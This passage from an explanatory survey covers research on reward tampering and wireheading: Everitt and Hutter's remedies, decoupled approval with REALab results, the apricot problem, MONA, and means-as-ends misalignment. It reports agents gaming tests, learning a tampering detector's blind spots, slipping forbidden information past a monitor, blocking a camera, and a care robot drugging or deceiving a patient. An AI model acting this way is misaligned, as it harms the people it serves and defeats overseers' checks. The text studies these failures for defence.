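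If there is no path, the agent has no motive to tamper, but it may lack a motive even when there is a path. For example, if the reward function already gave the maximum in every state, editing it would gain the agent nothing.

The diagrams are also reliable only if the influences they leave out are really absent. They assume that nothing else in the world responds to the agent's reward function. If other agents could read it, the agent might edit it to convince them that it will cooperate. For agents that plan for changes to their values, the diagrams further assume that corrections reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise, these agents might tamper to see how the user reacts. The analysis also concerns the objective the designers wrote down, but training may produce an agent that pursues something else.

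### Fake diamonds

Scoring the future with the current reward function doesn't prevent input tampering. In a second grid, the agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can stick a picture of a diamond on its own lens by standing on a certain tile. This doesn't change the reward function, which gives a high score when the lens is covered in fake diamonds.

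Everitt and Hutter offer two remedies. In the first, the reward function depends on everything the agent has seen and done. In this grid, it could reward the agent only for taking one step up, one to the right, and then stopping, which is the best way to deliver the diamond. Such a reward function exists whenever some fixed strategy reliably achieves the goal. But a designer who knew the strategy could simply program it, so this remedy mainly proves that a solution exists.

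The second remedy follows Hibbard and computes the reward from the agent's beliefs. If a well-informed agent sticks a fake diamond on its lens, it believes the diamond there is fake, so the fake earns it no reward. But the reward function has to read those beliefs, and their format can change. One version of the agent's model might record "90 per cent sure that the diamond is in the goal area" as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. The agent therefore has to judge its plans with its present model as well as its present reward function, so that it has no motive to make such changes.

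The analysis also suggests that an agent and its reward function should share a camera, because the agent would lose information it needs by covering it. If the hospital gave the reward function a separate camera, a robot that pursued reward could cover that camera and still see where it was going.

### Treating reward as evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe an agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that function instead of the reward.

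This alone isn't enough. Suppose an agent at a chessboard thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its task is to win and a one-third chance that its task is to lose. A lost game is worth −1 if the task is to win and 1 if the task is to lose, and a neutral position is worth 0 in both cases. The agent could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. A lost game should earn that reward only if the task is to lose, so the agent would become certain that this was its task. It therefore expects a utility of 1 from this plan and 0 from staying neutral, and chooses the plan.

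Everitt and Hutter prevent this by constraining which actions the agent may take. For each state an action might lead to, the agent predicts both the reward it will observe and the reward it should receive according to its current beliefs about the utility function. It may take the action only if the two predictions agree. If the agent rigged the sensor, it would be certain of observing a 1, but its beliefs about the utility function give a 1 only a one-third chance, so the constraint forbids the plan.

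Losing without touching the sensor passes the test, because both predictions give a 1 the same one-third chance. But it is worth only

2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

so the agent prefers to stay neutral. Everitt and Hutter compare the principle to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your opinion about whether there is milk inside, though seeing the milk should. Someone who decides to hold a picture of milk in front of their eyes already knows what they will see.

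This approach spares designers from having to list every form of tampering. In a simulation with 20 states and ten possible utility functions, an ordinary agent always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constraint limited the new agent to states in which its sensor was accurate.

To set up the constraint, the researchers had to give the agent two states in which they knew the sensor was accurate. The theory also covers only one action followed by one reward, so extending it to an agent that acts for months is still an open problem. The constraint also permits some tampering. It allows a sensor stuck at 0 in a neutral position, where the agent expects a 0 anyway, but the agent has no motive to cause this.

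### Asking about a different action

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues separate the action an agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current strategy, carries out one and asks for approval of the other. Approval is a judgement of the action's overall merit, including its long-term effects, and the agent maximises it one step at a time.

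Suppose the care robot is equally likely to help with the hip exercises or press a hidden button. The patient rates the exercises 5 and would rate pressing the button 1, but pressing it adds 10 to any rating she gives at that moment. If she rates the action the robot has just taken, the exercises get 5 and the button gets 11, so training favours the button. Under the new scheme, the robot presses the button half the time regardless of which action she is rating. This adds an average of 5 to each action's rating, so the exercises average 10 and the button averages 6, and training favours the exercises.

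Uesato and colleagues proved that tampering doesn't change the average training update if it adds the same amount to every rating. They then tested the method in REALab, the simulated world whose movable blocks store the agent's feedback. The agent could collect small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door to reach a large one worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback was ever wrong by more than 10.

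| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that it could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent presumably reflects accidents. The agent that asked about a separate action did no worse. Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary reward with approval judged one step at a time, which cut tampering from 78 to 18 per cent. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true reward, and a person would give less consistent answers. People would also find it harder to judge actions they never see carried out.

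In tests, the detector caught all the tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that trained against it eventually learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46 per cent of episodes, that agent tampered without setting the detector off.

### Learning not to tamper, or learning what the goal is

On Arbital, Yudkowsky contrasts two approaches to the apricot problem, in which an agent learns to fetch apricots until it becomes able to reach the wire behind the reward button. One is to train the agent not to tamper. Designers would repeatedly give it new powers and new shortcuts, along with a second signal that means "that was a fake way to earn the reward". Later they would switch off the second signal, give the agent still more powers, and see whether it left the new shortcuts alone. To pass, it would also have to use its new powers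 to get better at producing apricots, since an agent that had stopped learning would leave the shortcuts alone too.

Alternatively, designers could look for a method that identifies the apricot as the cause of the reward while the agent is still only watching, and keeps the agent pursuing apricots as it grows more powerful. Yudkowsky thinks the first approach is closer to something people could try with existing tools, but suspects it may teach only a particular kind of restraint.

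If a stranger started interfering with the reward button, an agent that wanted apricots would keep fetching them, while an agent that had learned not to interfere might follow the stranger's signal, because the agent itself would not be interfering.

REALab's detector resembles the second signal, but it stayed on throughout training and the agent learned its blind spots. The result therefore shows a risk of penalising tampering, but not what happens after the penalties stop. Among the other designs, decoupled approval would cancel the bonus if the stranger added 10 to every rating, just as it does when the agent is responsible. The agent that ignores future changes to its reward function would accept the stranger's edit as readily as the user's.

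### Approval without hindsight

Many forms of tampering take several steps, with an early action that makes a later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the training incentive for such plans. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. In MONA it gets credit only for

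r_t + a_t

where a_t is an overseer's judgement, made without seeing the outcome, of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

The first experiment with MONA used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that had to write ten tests for a program and then write the program. It received one reward for writing correct tests and another for passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that all had the same answer, so a nearly useless program could pass them. MONA used the same two rewards but didn't let the second one reinforce how the model wrote the tests. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests. In another text task, ordinary training taught a model to slip forbidden information past a monitor, and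 MONA didn't.

A third experiment used a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can push in both if it first blocks the camera with one of them. This increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

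The overseer's approval must not depend on how things turn out. In one experiment, a fixed copy of a model finished the task and its result was used as the approval. The cheating came back because the agent learned to steer the copy. Consulting better forecasters can cause the same problem. If an overseer asked a prediction market how much reward an action would lead to, the traders might spot a hidden trick and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would unknowingly approve the trick.

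MONA doesn't help with cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the stored answer. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough to judge.

Agents trained with MONA also miss good plans that no overseer would recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues propose the method for future systems whose plans people can't follow. They don't recommend it for present systems, because they think better monitoring is enough for those.

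### Means that look like ends

An agent that learns its goal from people's choices may also mistake a means to what they want for the end itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. To help her, an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and find healthier ice cream in the second.

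Marklund and colleagues show with a three-state model that the mistake can have severe consequences even when it is small. In an everyday version of the model, an ordinary day is worth 0 to the patient, a day of packing −1, and a one-day holiday 100. She gets a chance to pack after about 100 ordinary days. If she always packs and then leaves, she averages (100 − 1) / 102 ≈ 0.97 a day.

The robot sees that she packs willingly, so it assigns packing a value of 5, compared with 100 for the holiday. It calculates that letting her leave is worth (100 + 5) / 102 ≈ 1.03 a day, while keeping her packing forever is worth 5 a day. It therefore keeps her packing, which actually gives her −1 a day, the lowest average possible.

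A common way of learning rewards can lead to this error. It assumes that people choose between two sequences of events by adding up the reward in each, but people also consider where each sequence leaves them. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps in this way, the method learns how promising each state is instead of how good it is in itself, given enough data. To separate the two, a learner would have to model people's expectations as well as their tastes, which Marklund and colleagues doubt anyone can do perfectly. They proved the severe result only for their small example, but they expect similar problems wherever the best states are rare and the steps towards them are easy to repeat.

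MONA's approval is also a judgement of how promising an action is, so it would be dangerous as an ordinary reward, and MONA needs its short horizon to use it safely. If an ordinary day scores 0, the patient's prospects score about 97 on a packing day and about 99 on the holiday. An agent that added up these scores over the year would keep her packing, because each packing day adds about 97, while an agent that picks the best next step would let her leave for the higher score.

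### Which designs also protect people?

In the grid with the rocks, the user's only role is to correct the agent, so an agent that ignores future changes to its reward function has no motive to manipulate the user. But if the reward function scores the patient's mood, the agent still has a motive to drug her tea, because she is part of the state it is supposed to improve.

The constraint on agents that treat reward as evidence might forbid the drugged tea, because the robot would be sure of seeing a 10 after drugging her, while a 10 might be much less likely given its beliefs about what she values. But if the robot is already convinced that she values feeling pleasant above all, both predictions will be 10 and the constraint will allow the drug. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that some utility functions place value directly on delusion, and they need to exclude these from the functions the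 agent considers possible.

Decoupled approval works against a drug that makes the patient rate everything more highly by the same amount, but it can fail against persuasion. Suppose the robot tells her that the tea is medicine, and this raises her rating of the tea from 1 to 10 while leaving her rating of the exercises at 5. If the robot serves the tea with probability p, the tea's average rating is

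(1 − p) × 1 + p × 10 = 1 + 9p

which exceeds 5 once p is above about 44 per cent. Below that level, training still favours the exercises. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and suspect that their method may remain safe while an agent seldom takes them. A lie that the patient remembered the next day would be more dangerous, because it would raise the tea's rating even on days when the robot didn't serve it.

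MONA would help if somebody at the hospital judged each of the robot's actions before seeing the evening's rating. The robot would then get no credit for the rating of 10 that followed when it drugged the tea, and an overseer who saw it do so would mark the action down. Farquhar and colleagues note that the agent still has a motive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for example by making a bad action sound wise.

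Hibbard's design would remove the motive for all of these shortcuts if the robot's goal were for the patient's life to go well. The designers would have to find that concept in the robot's model and distinguish it from her mood, her reports and her doctor's opinion. They could test a candidate concept by describing a contented patient whose hip isn't healing and checking how highly the robot's utility function scores the scene. They would need to read the score directly rather than ask the robot, because a robot that cared about their approval could also give the right answer.
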